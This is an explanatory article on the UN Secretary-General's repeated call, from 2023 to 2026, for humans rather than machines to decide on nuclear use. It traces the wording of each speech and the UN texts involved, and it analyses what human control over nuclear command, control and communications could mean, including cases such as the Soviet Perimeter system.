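# The UN Secretary-General's Call for Humans to Keep Nuclear Launch Decisions

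## The Secretary-General, the 2023 policy brief and the 2024 summit

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has been Secretary-General of the United Nations since January 2017. Since 2023 he has repeatedly used speeches to ask governments to ensure that humans, never machines, make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This call does not appear in *A New Agenda for Peace*, the policy brief on peace and security that he gave member states in July 2023, although the brief deals with both nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2024 the member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which covers some of the same subjects.

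The call concerns the nine nuclear-armed states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that they together held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. They had deployed about 4,012 with operational forces and kept just over half of those on ballistic missiles at high alert.

| State | Warheads, January 2026 (estimate) | Permanent member of the Security Council |
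|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | Yes |
| United States | 5,042 | Yes |
| China | 620 | Yes |
| France | 370 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Yes |
| India | 190 | No |
| Pakistan | 170 | No |
| Israel | 90 | No |
| North Korea | 60 | No |

The five permanent members are also the five "nuclear-weapon States" that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises, and they own about 96 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. The term "nuclear-armed states" covers all nine countries that have nuclear weapons, including the four that *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) places outside the treaty.

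### Nuclear command, control and communications

A government that owns nuclear weapons also needs a way to detect an attack, decide how to respond and get an order through to its forces. Specialists call the people, sensors, computers and links that do this work nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard it has to meet as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the damage around them, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict, because a safeguard against unauthorised use can also fail or cause delay when the order is real.

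The chain begins with warning. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. Computers compare the readings with preset thresholds and automatically raise an alert when the readings exceed them. The American system requires more than one sensor for this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so a single fault is less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

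The alert goes to command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other information. Software calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive. The president, who alone can authorise nuclear use, then consults advisers and decides. All of this, including detection, has to happen in under thirty minutes. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, in 1957, could already reach the continental United States in that time.

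If the president orders a launch, command centres send an authenticated message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Submarines are the hardest to reach because water blocks most radio waves, so the Navy broadcasts to them continuously at very low frequencies from about ten fixed sites. Aircraft can relay the order if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. The network consists of about 250 systems, many of them from the Cold War. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising it between 2025 and 2034.

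Much of this chain has been automatic for decades. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, list software for merging sensor data and characterising a threat, tracking the readiness of the forces, setting out options for commanders, and composing the launch message once a human has decided. Most of it is decision support, meaning it gathers, filters or ranks information and options for a person who then decides, and none of it makes the decision to launch.

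AI could be used at three main points in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In warning, it could combine readings from many sensors faster than present software, tell warheads from decoys and screen out false alarms. In decision support, it could recommend courses of action within moments. In targeting, it could keep revising the list of targets and strike options as new intelligence arrives. It could also route messages around damaged links. Saltini and her co-authors think the United States has very likely begun this work, but they infer this from public statements because the details are secret. In one such statement in 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, described AI as central to modernising NC3 and said that humans would keep the final authority over nuclear use.

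In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. Su and colleagues cite the case to illustrate what immature or poorly tested systems can do. AI outside NC3 can also affect nuclear decisions. SIPRI (2025) points out that its use in ordinary military systems may change the conditions in which leaders make these decisions, for instance by reducing the time it takes to detect a threat and coordinate a response in a crisis. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said there were 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead.

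Other countries' arrangements differ from the American one. Russia's system is comparably large and old, and also has a single decision-maker. China's is simpler, with less Cold War hardware to replace, and the term NC3 there refers mainly to command-and-control software. India and Pakistan both place nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by their prime ministers. Official information is scarce. SIPRI (2026) surveyed AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States, and had to rely on technical, media and industry reports because clear official positions were lacking. Guterres is therefore making the same short demand of nine governments whose systems differ and are largely hidden from him.

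### What the Charter lets a Secretary-General do

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, contains little about the office Guterres holds. The relevant articles are in Chapter XV, which covers the Secretariat, the permanent staff he heads.

Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the "chief administrative officer" of the organisation. The General Assembly, in which all member states sit, appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon States, can each veto a candidate. Article 98 requires the Secretary-General to serve as chief administrative officer at meetings of the main UN bodies, perform other functions they assign, and report every year to the Assembly on the organisation's work. Article 99 gives the office its political reach by allowing the Secretary-General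 to "bring to the attention of the Security Council any matter" that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security. He needs no government's permission to do so, and Article 100 forbids him to take instructions from any government.

These articles don't allow him to give orders to states. Under Article 99 he can bring a danger to the Council's attention, and its members then decide what, if anything, to do about it. The Council can bind states, because under Article 25 all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. But a decision on a substantive matter needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, which hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, could therefore each veto a binding decision on who or what may launch them. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have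 no veto, though a permanent member might use its own on their behalf.

In the General Assembly, each state has one vote and none has a veto. The Charter expressly lets the Assembly consider the principles governing disarmament, but it can then only "make recommendations". A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Assembly can therefore outvote the nuclear-armed states but cannot compel them to comply.

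### From the 2020 declaration to the Pact for the Future

The policy brief and the Pact both came out of a process that began in September 2020, when heads of state and government marked the UN's 75th anniversary by adopting a declaration, General Assembly resolution 75/1. In it they promised to promote peace and prevent conflicts, and they asked Guterres to recommend ways to deal with global threats. He responded in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, a report that covered subjects from climate change to digital technology. Its proposals included a new agenda for peace and a Summit of the Future at which world leaders would agree on what to do.

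States took up the idea of a summit, and in September 2022 the General Assembly agreed in resolution 76/307 how it would work and invited the Secretary-General to contribute recommendations. He did so in eleven policy briefs during 2023, each expanding on proposals in *Our Common Agenda*. The ninth, the United Nations' *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), is dated 3 July, and Guterres launched it in New York on 20 July. The briefs on education and on modernising the UN came later.

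The brief offers proposals for member states to consider, though it is sometimes taken for UN policy. In its summary, Guterres explains that he has been invited to provide inputs to the preparations for the summit, and describes the document as "one such input". In *Launching New Agenda for Peace Policy Brief*, Guterres (2023) told the assembled diplomats that every brief in the series was meant to support their deliberations, and he urged them to debate this one. The brief contains twelve sets of proposals, including a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems that function without human control. Guterres presents the proposals as steps that would help "if implemented by Member States".

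States contributed to the brief but did not write it. According to its Annex I, the Secretariat asked every member state and more than 50 regional organisations for their views. Thirty-three of the UN's 193 member states sent individual written replies. Written replies also came from three groups of states, which represented other members too, and from ten regional and other organisations. Secretariat officials also met ambassadors through the UN's five regional groupings and held three expert meetings with states, one of them on reducing strategic risks and transnational threats. Civil society sent nearly 100 submissions, and more than 200 people from across the UN system took part in internal consultations on subjects that included disarmament and new technologies.

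The wide consultation behind the brief gives it more standing than a paper drafted by one office alone. But states could not strike out any of the text and did not have to accept it, so a government that disliked a recommendation could leave it aside once negotiations began.

The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia led the negotiations that produced the Pact, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote as resolution 79/1 on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future. It has two annexes, one on digital cooperation and one on future generations. According to the United Nations' *About the Pact*, the three texts contain 363 specific commitments, 261 of them for member states. Guterres's role now is to help carry out what states agreed, and he chairs the committee that steers the UN's own share of the work. Heads of state and government are due to review the Pact in 2028. Member states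 decided what the Pact would say about nuclear weapons and AI, and it need not match what Guterres had asked for in the brief or in his speeches.

### How much authority each kind of text has

The Charter does not rank documents, but they can be ranked roughly by who has accepted the words and what that acceptance obliges them to do. The ranking below runs from weakest to strongest.

| Text | Who has accepted the wording | What it obliges states to do |
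|---|---|---|
| Speech by the Secretary-General | The Secretary-General | Nothing |
| Policy brief | The Secretary-General, after the Secretariat has consulted states | Nothing |
| Assembly resolution passed by vote | The states that voted for it | Nothing in law; it recommends |
| Assembly resolution adopted by consensus | All states, in the sense that none forced a vote | Nothing in law; it recommends, with fewer excuses for ignoring it |
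| Treaty | The states that join it | To comply, as a matter of law |

The policy brief and the speech both express the Secretary-General's opinion, but the brief ranks slightly higher because the Assembly had asked for such papers, states had a chance to comment, and the brief circulated as an Assembly document. The UN's published text of the launch speech is marked "Not an official record."

Resolutions adopted by vote and by consensus have the same legal force, since the Assembly can only recommend to states either way. The difference is political. A vote records which states were against, and a nuclear-armed state on that list can truthfully say that it never accepted the text. A state that joins a consensus cannot fully make that claim, though it can still put reservations on record. Consensus also tends to make the text less clear, because negotiators weaken a sentence until nobody objects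 to it. The wording that survives becomes agreed language, which diplomats can reuse in later texts without restarting the argument. On this subject, a milder resolution that all nine nuclear-armed states let through is probably worth more than a strong one that they all opposed, since only those nine could carry it out.

A treaty has more legal force than both because it creates legal duties, but only for the states that join. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have built nuclear arsenals. The Pact is not a treaty, although the UN describes it as an "international agreement", and no parliament had to ratify it. Its 261 commitments are political promises, so a government can ignore one without breaking any law.

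## What the Secretary-General has asked for, document by document

Guterres does not write in *A New Agenda for Peace* that humans must make every decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN policy brief has 89 numbered paragraphs and includes one set of recommendations on nuclear weapons and another on new military technologies, but neither set includes the call. The brief covers nuclear risk, AI and human control over weapons, but Guterres does not combine them.

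### What the policy brief contains

The first of the brief's twelve sets of proposals is Action 1, "Eliminate nuclear weapons". In its opening paragraph, paragraph 57, Guterres warns that arms control is eroding and that a "qualitative race", a competition to build better nuclear weapons, is under way. He welcomes a January 2022 statement in which the Security Council's five permanent members reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But he thinks reducing the risk of nuclear use is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake, and he wants states to get rid of the weapons altogether.

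He then asks every state to recommit to a world free of nuclear weapons. Until that world exists, nuclear-armed states should commit never to use these weapons, take steps "to avoid mistakes or miscalculations", and develop transparency and confidence-building measures, such as crisis hotlines. They should also speed up the disarmament they have already promised and give nuclear weapons a smaller role in their security strategies. The states with the largest arsenals should negotiate further limits. The Security Council should commit to punitive measures against any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons.

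The request to avoid mistakes comes closest to the call for human control. A machine that launched missiles on a false alarm would be making such a mistake, so keeping people in charge of launch decisions is one way to meet the request. Setting up a hotline or adding a radar is another, and Guterres leaves the choice to governments. A state could therefore accept everything in Action 1 without taking a position on who or what makes launch decisions. Action 1 is also more demanding than the call in one respect, since a government that had committed never to use its nuclear weapons would have no launch decision left to reserve for humans.

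Guterres discusses new technology mainly under Action 11, on emerging domains of conflict. In paragraph 72 he lists concerns about new military technologies, including their accuracy, reliability and human control over them. He asks for national and international rules to deal with the risks, including "their intersection with other threats, such as nuclear weapons". This is the brief's most direct link between new technology and nuclear weapons, but he makes no recommendation about it. His recommendations under Action 11 deal with cyberspace, outer space, autonomous weapons, AI and biological risks, and none of them mentions nuclear weapons.

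In paragraph 42, on preventing direct clashes between major powers, Guterres similarly asks for more transparency about military postures and doctrines, "including those related to new technologies". A nuclear-armed state could meet this request by publishing how its forces use AI, even if they used it in launch decisions.

Guterres firmly demands human control only in paragraph 75, which covers lethal autonomous weapons systems. He calls machines that can kill without human involvement "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". He wants a treaty by 2026 to ban systems that function without human control or oversight and that no army could use in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The treaty should also regulate all other autonomous weapons. A computer that fired nuclear missiles on its own might well fit his description, but he does not mention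 one. When he previewed this recommendation to the Security Council two weeks after the date on the brief, he listed the nuclear principle separately.

In paragraph 76, which deals with AI in general, Guterres suggests that states consider creating a global body to reduce the risks AI poses to peace and security. He suggests they learn from existing organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He also recommends a multilateral process to develop "norms, rules and principles" for military uses of AI, with industry, universities and civil society taking part. Such a process could take up the call for humans to keep nuclear launch decisions, since nuclear command is a military use, but Guterres does not ask for this either.

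### The Security Council in July 2023

The call dates from 18 July 2023 at the latest, two days before Guterres launched the brief. That day, the Security Council held its first debate on AI, convened by the United Kingdom. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) told members that generative AI, which produces text and images, had "shocked and impressed" him, and that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. He called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics "deeply alarming".

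Most of Guterres's requests that day came from the New Agenda for Peace, a brief he described as "upcoming". He went through its three recommendations on AI and its proposed treaty on autonomous weapons. He then urged states, "in addition to the recommendations of the New Agenda for Peace", to agree on the general principle that human control and agency "are essential for nuclear weapons and should never be withdrawn". The phrase "in addition to" is better evidence than any search of the brief's text that Guterres himself did not count this principle among its recommendations.

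Guterres did not explain why the brief lacked the principle. The idea may have come too late for a text dated 3 July, or the Secretariat may have left it out on purpose. He told the Council that the Summit of the Future would be "an ideal opportunity for decisions" on many of the issues he had raised, which suggests he wanted states to act on the principle.

The call may predate July 2023, because an early version may appear in one of the three documents the brief drew on: Guterres's 2018 disarmament agenda, *Our Common Agenda* (2021), and the April 2023 report of the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, a panel that advised him on international cooperation. In the brief, he cites the 2018 agenda for the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons and builds on it to protect civilians from explosive weapons. He also cites it on disarmament and insecurity in two 2024 speeches. He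 does not credit it with the human-control principle in the brief or in either speech. Even if one of the three documents contains an early version, the call would still be missing from the brief.

### The General Assembly in September 2023

Guterres summarised the brief's position on nuclear weapons in a message on 9 August 2023, the anniversary of the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. According to Global Issues' *Guterres warns against nuclear catastrophe risk in message to Nagasaki memorial* (2023), he spoke of recommitting to a world without nuclear weapons and strengthening the norms against their use and spread. He said that until nuclear weapons were eliminated, the states that had them "must commit to never use them". The message summarises Action 1 fairly but does not address who or what should decide to launch them.

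Guterres repeated the call on 26 September, the International Day for the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons, which the General Assembly marks each year with a high-level meeting. In *Secretary-General Urges Nuclear Weapons Consigned to History amid ‘Worrisome’ Arms Race*, he asked the nuclear-weapon States to meet their disarmament obligations and commit never to use the weapons, and he asked all states to recommit to the existing disarmament treaties. He also called for a dialogue on every category of nuclear weapon, the growing interplay between nuclear and conventional forces, and the connection between nuclear weapons and emerging technologies such as AI. He ended this last request by insisting that people stay "in control of and responsible for" every decision to use these weapons.

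In the next sentence he turned to the brief and said disarmament and conflict prevention were at its heart. A listener could easily have concluded that the call came from the brief, especially as two months had passed since he told the Security Council otherwise. The published text of the speech gives the same impression, with a paragraph break between the two statements.

A similar speech Guterres made a year earlier helps to date the idea. *UN chief calls for an end to 'nuclear blackmail'*, from UN News, reports that he used the same international day in September 2022 to preview his New Agenda for Peace. He spoke of the blurring line between strategic and conventional weapons and of "the nexus with new domains of cyber and outer space". In the matching passage of the 2023 speech, he mentioned AI instead of cyber and outer space, and the sentence on human decisions came straight after.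 OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two speeches. Guterres never gave a reason for the change, but ChatGPT's release is the most likely one, given what he told the Security Council about generative AI in July 2023.

Nearly 80 speakers followed the Secretary-General that day, and the UN press officers' summary, *As States Again Rattle Nuclear Sabres, Secretary-General Says World Too Long Under*, leaves out his sentence on human decisions. It does cover his warnings about nuclear threats, his demand that the nuclear-weapon States lead the way and his hopes for the brief.

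### The speeches of 2024

Guterres did not call for humans to keep nuclear launch decisions when he addressed the Security Council in March 2024, although the audience was ideal because all five nuclear-weapon States have permanent seats there. Japan had convened the Council to discuss nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation. In *Disarmament Now Only Viable Path to Vanquish Senseless, Suicidal Shadow of Nuclear*, he asked those States to act in six areas: dialogue, an end to nuclear threats, a halt to testing, progress on the disarmament they had promised, an agreement not to use nuclear weapons first, and cuts in warhead numbers.

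Under dialogue, he wanted confidence-building measures to cover "the nexus between nuclear weapons and new technologies and domains". This is close to his wording of the previous September, but this time he did not add that humans must decide, so that call was evidently not yet a standard part of his nuclear speeches. He also warned that an accidental launch was only "one mistake, one miscalculation, one rash act away". He correctly cited the brief for its first action on eliminating nuclear weapons.

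Guterres repeated the call on 7 June 2024, addressing the Arms Control Association, an American non-governmental organisation. *Secretary-General's video message to the Annual Conference of the Arms Control Association* (Guterres, 2024) first restates several of his March demands to the nuclear-weapon States, then extends the call beyond them. Until states had eliminated nuclear weapons, he said, "all countries must agree that any decision on nuclear use is made by humans", not by "machines or algorithms".

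This version was more precise than the earlier ones because it named what should not take the decision and limited the demand to the period before disarmament. Demanding only that a human should decide can sound like accepting nuclear use whenever a human orders it. Guterres, who wants nuclear weapons abolished, had reason to expect that objection, and the limit answers it by making the demand a temporary safeguard. The message came three and a half months before the Summit of the Future, while states were negotiating the Pact, but he was addressing arms control experts and no government had to reply.

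Four days after the General Assembly adopted the Pact, it held its 2024 meeting for the international day. In *In High-Level Meeting Marking International Day, Secretary-General Urges Nuclear-Weapon States*, Guterres welcomed the Pact as a new global commitment to revive the disarmament system. He asked the nuclear-weapon States to promise never to use their weapons and to be as transparent as possible about them, and he asked Russia and the United States to resume reductions. He did not mention AI or human decisions, although his September 2023 speech had included the call for humans to keep nuclear launch decisions.

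On 19 December 2024 he addressed AI more broadly, urging the Security Council to set up international guardrails without delay. UN Geneva (2024) reported his concern that AI was developing faster than humanity's ability to govern it, raising questions about accountability and human oversight of decisions. The headline was his line that humanity's fate cannot be left to algorithms, which he repeated when he next called in the Council for humans to keep nuclear launch decisions.

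### Two versions in one week, September 2025

On 24 September 2025 the Republic of Korea chaired another Security Council debate on AI. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, shows that Guterres set out four priorities, the first being human control over the use of force. He said that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions, and that human control and judgement must be present in every use of force. He asked again for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. He also said that until states eliminated nuclear weapons, "any decision on their use must rest with humans, not machines".

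He had also made the call in the Council's first AI debate, but as a separate principle after other proposals. In 2025 he based it on a general rule that humans must control every use of force, which includes the most destructive one. This gives the call a better foundation, but also ties it to the argument over autonomous weapons, on which states have been negotiating for years.

The UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, confirms the wording of the demand but leaves out the condition about elimination. Although the transcript is machine-generated, it is the better source on this point because it includes the whole sentence.

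In the same speech, Guterres described a report on military AI that he had presented to the General Assembly after it passed a resolution on the subject in December 2024. According to the United Nations transcript, he had recommended in the report that states start "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He mentioned the report under his second priority, regulation, and did not connect it with the nuclear demand he had made under the first. His remarks to the Council are therefore no evidence that the report contains that demand.

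Two days later he gave the General Assembly a different version. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the Plenary Meeting on the International Day*, Guterres (2025) told nuclear-armed states to return to dialogue and to adopt transparency and confidence-building measures against "catastrophic miscalculation". He also said they must make sure that humans always keep "full responsibility and accountability for any decision to use nuclear weapons".

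These measures closely follow Action 1 of the brief, which also asks for dialogue, transparency, confidence-building and steps against miscalculation. Guterres had now put the call into the list where it would have fitted in 2023. But he had also loosened it by asking for human accountability, since a person can be accountable for a decision without having made it. He did not mention machines, algorithms or AI in the speech. On the earlier day he had said that humans must decide, and he did not say whether he meant the same thing this time.

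### The Security Council in November 2026

AI and weapons remained one of his main subjects in 2026. In Geneva that July, he opened the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance by calling for worldwide controls on the technology. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) begins with his alarm about chips designed for civilian use moving to the battlefield.

He repeated the nuclear call on 24 November 2026, in a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) that he warned of three dangers from unregulated AI: its use in war, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between states. On the use of AI in war, he said that integrating it with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be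 a recipe for catastrophe. He added that as long as nuclear weapons exist, only humans may decide to use them.

Observador's *Guterres alerta que IA no comando nuclear seria "receita para catástrofe"* (2026), a Portuguese news report from the agency Lusa, also includes both points and puts the phrase about catastrophe in quotation marks. Two agencies writing in different languages agree on the substance, so there is little doubt that Guterres said it. Their paraphrases are less reliable for exact wording, such as whether he spoke of "the decision" or "any decision".

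The reference to NC3, the network around the decision to use nuclear weapons, is new. In all the earlier versions, Guterres had spoken only of that decision or of nuclear weapons in general. His warning goes further than the demand that came with it. An American official who agrees with General Cotton that AI should help modernise NC3 while humans keep the final authority could accept the demand, but could hardly accept the warning that any integration of AI leads to catastrophe.

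Autonomous weapons still got most of the attention. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) introduced the debate with the Secretary-General's statement that "killer robots must have no place in our future". He also asked states to start negotiating the treaty, which in the brief he had wanted them to finish by 2026.

### How the wording changed

The table compares the six versions of the call. The last column refers only to the wording of the demand, since Guterres wants nuclear weapons eliminated in any case.

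| Date | Audience | Verb | What it covers | Limited to the time before elimination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Security Council, debate on AI | "urge agreement"; control "should never be withdrawn" | Human agency and control over nuclear weapons | No |
| 26 September 2023 | General Assembly, international day | Humans "must always be in control of and responsible for" | Every decision on nuclear use | No |
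| 7 June 2024 | Arms Control Association | All countries "must agree" | Any decision on nuclear use, which humans must make | Yes |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council, debate on AI | "must rest with" humans | Any decision on their use | Yes |
| 26 September 2025 | General Assembly, international day | States possessing the weapons "must also ensure" | Human responsibility and accountability for any decision to use them | No |
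| 24 November 2026 | Security Council, debate on technology and conflict | "must rest with" humans alone (Xinhua's paraphrase) | The decision to use them, with a warning about AI in NC3 | Yes |

The first version is the broadest, because human control over nuclear weapons could include how they are guarded, moved and aimed as well as whether anyone fires them. From September 2023 Guterres focused on the decision to use them, a narrower request that is easier for a government to endorse. The warning of November 2026 broadened the subject again, but he did not turn it into a separate demand on NC3.

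The Secretary-General first included the time limit in the version for the Arms Control Association and kept it in both later Security Council speeches, but he left it out of both General Assembly versions. Those General Assembly meetings exist to promote the elimination of nuclear weapons, so he may have thought it unnecessary there. He also mentions responsibility only in the General Assembly versions. The two speeches of September 2025 therefore seem more likely to differ because he words the call differently for each forum than because he changed his mind within two days.

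He has also varied what he asks governments to do. In July 2023 and June 2024 he asked for an agreement, which states would have to reach together and would normally put in writing. In the General Assembly in September 2025 he asked each nuclear-armed state to ensure human responsibility, which a government could do through its own secret procedures without promising anything to anyone. In the other three versions he said what must be true of nuclear decisions without saying who should guarantee it.

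## What a human decision to use nuclear weapons means

In none of his six versions of the call does Guterres explain what counts as a human decision, and the governments that agree with him have not settled the question either. FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), a workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that four of the five nuclear-weapon States had accepted that humans should control nuclear decisions. The participants knew of no agreed understanding of what this means in practice. Officials and experts use similar words for at least four demands:

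- A human makes the decision to use the weapon.
- Humans control every action that informs or carries out that decision.
- Humans keep control and oversight of the whole NC3 system.
- No system may start a launch by itself.

Many officials use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) gives the Pentagon's 2012 definition, under which a person has to select the target and authorise the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, which otherwise goes ahead. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, US Air Force and Space Force officials want humans in the loop or "at least on" it. Taken literally, "on the loop" would permit a launch that nobody had chosen, as long as someone could have stopped it, although the same officials rule out letting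 a machine decide alone.

### What each demand requires

Most versions of the call require that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons before any are launched. They leave open whether people or machines tell that person an attack is under way and draw up the options.

Control of every action covers the steps before and after that choice. Several nuclear-armed states have used wording that keeps humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Early warning and intelligence inform the decision, while composing and sending the launch message execute it. The scope of this wording depends on which actions count as "critical", and Su and colleagues point out that no state has fully explained this. If the word covered every step, a state with a modern arsenal could hardly comply, because many steps are already automatic. A workable version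 would let machines perform the automatic steps and require people to check the results.

Control of the whole NC3 system applies all the time, even when nobody is considering a launch. States have discussed what such control involves mainly in connection with autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report in which states wanted operators to be able to exercise judgement; limit the targets and the duration, area and scale of use; change the mission; and interrupt or switch off the system. Oversight is weaker than control. For example, an official who reviews a warning program's error rate every month oversees it but may be unable to stop it at short notice.

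Under the ban on machine-started launches, software may raise an alarm, but it may not begin a launch or release the authority for one unless a person orders it to at the time. The ban has to permit alarms, or it would outlaw every automatic warning system now in service. It also closes a loophole in the demand for a human decision. A leader who switches on an automatic retaliation system has arguably decided to use nuclear weapons if certain things happen, so a government could claim that a human made the decision. But even under the ban, once somebody has ordered a launch, software could still choose the number of weapons and their targets, which are a large part of the decision.

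The table applies the four demands to six hard cases.

| Case | A human decides | Humans control every critical action | Humans control the whole system | No machine starts a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic retaliation | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as deciding | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The Soviet Perimeter system | Allowed, because an officer decides | Forbidden, because a machine passes on the authority to launch | Doubtful, because national leaders can no longer step in | Forbidden, because a machine releases the authority |
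| Launch authority delegated to officers in advance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only if leaders can limit and withdraw it | Allowed |
| Nuclear-armed drone that steers itself after launch | Allowed if a person chose the target | Allowed if people set the route and limits | Allowed only if people can recall or disable it | Allowed if a person ordered the launch |
| AI warning that leaves a leader minutes | Allowed | Allowed only if people check the warning | Allowed only if people can override the software in time | Allowed |
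| AI-ranked list of strike options | Allowed | Allowed only if people check how the software made the list | Allowed only if people can correct or bypass the software | Allowed |

### Automatic retaliation and Perimeter

A fully automatic system would launch nuclear weapons without a human decision once it detected an attack. There is no reliable evidence that any government has built one, but *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives a reason a government might want to. It argues that a leader's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, while a computer programmed to retaliate would do so regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this argument with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. Results from all three groups gave some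 evidence, though not consistently, that an automated nuclear threat was more credible or more effective than an ordinary one.

The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. He could then fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

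RAND, an American research organisation, describes Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. It lists a false indication of attack by the system among three main ways an unintended nuclear war could begin. In the other accounts, a man in a bunker is part of the launch process. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that the system was not totally automatic, drawing on Valery Yarynich, who helped build it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes various safeguards and considers the system less automatic than the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. These descriptions rely on a few former insiders, so the details are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests.

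If they are right, Perimeter satisfies the demand for a human decision. But by the time the officer has to decide, the machine has already indicated that a nuclear weapon has exploded and that his superiors are dead. He is underground, possibly with no other source of information, and his only job is to retaliate in these circumstances. He can refuse, which could matter a great deal if the sensors were wrong, but a rule that requires only a human decision doesn't help him find out whether they were.

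### Delegated authority and self-steering weapons

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can also authorize officers in advance to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this for various circumstances. No machine is involved, so the arrangement fully satisfies the call, although the president may have no part in the decision and a rogue officer could start a nuclear war. The British wording, which promises human "political" control, is stricter because a submarine captain or a general is not a politician. India's published rules are also stricter because they allow only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority to approve nuclear use.

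Control of the whole system is the hardest requirement for delegation to meet. Leaders can limit delegated authority beforehand and withdraw it in peacetime, but it is meant for use when nobody can reach them.

Whether a human decides to use a nuclear-armed drone's weapon depends on how much people settle before the drone leaves. A ballistic missile also guides itself, and nobody can call it back, so a rule against all unsupervised flight would ban most of the world's deployed warheads. Su and colleagues add that technical and operational limits make constant human control from launch to impact nearly impossible for weapons generally. If an officer has fixed the target and the drone only steers around air defences, a person has decided on nuclear use in much the same way as with a missile. But if the drone can search for a target, or circle and choose when to strike, it makes part of that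 decision.

The United States similarly defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator, as quoted in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). The paper also notes that some attack drones can switch during a mission between waiting for a human's approval and acting on their own, so a drone could have a "human in the loop" at take-off but not an hour later. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban government spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon. Under the American definition, the ban would probably not cover a drone that only steered itself to a fixed target.

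### A warning that leaves minutes to decide

The United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads destroy them in their silos. Analysts often describe Russia's posture similarly. Launching on warning saves the missiles, but it forces a leader to rely on data from sensors and computers before any explosion confirms the attack. In 1979 Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, a member of President Carter's national security staff, objected to including the option in the American war plan. He wrote in a memorandum, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack.

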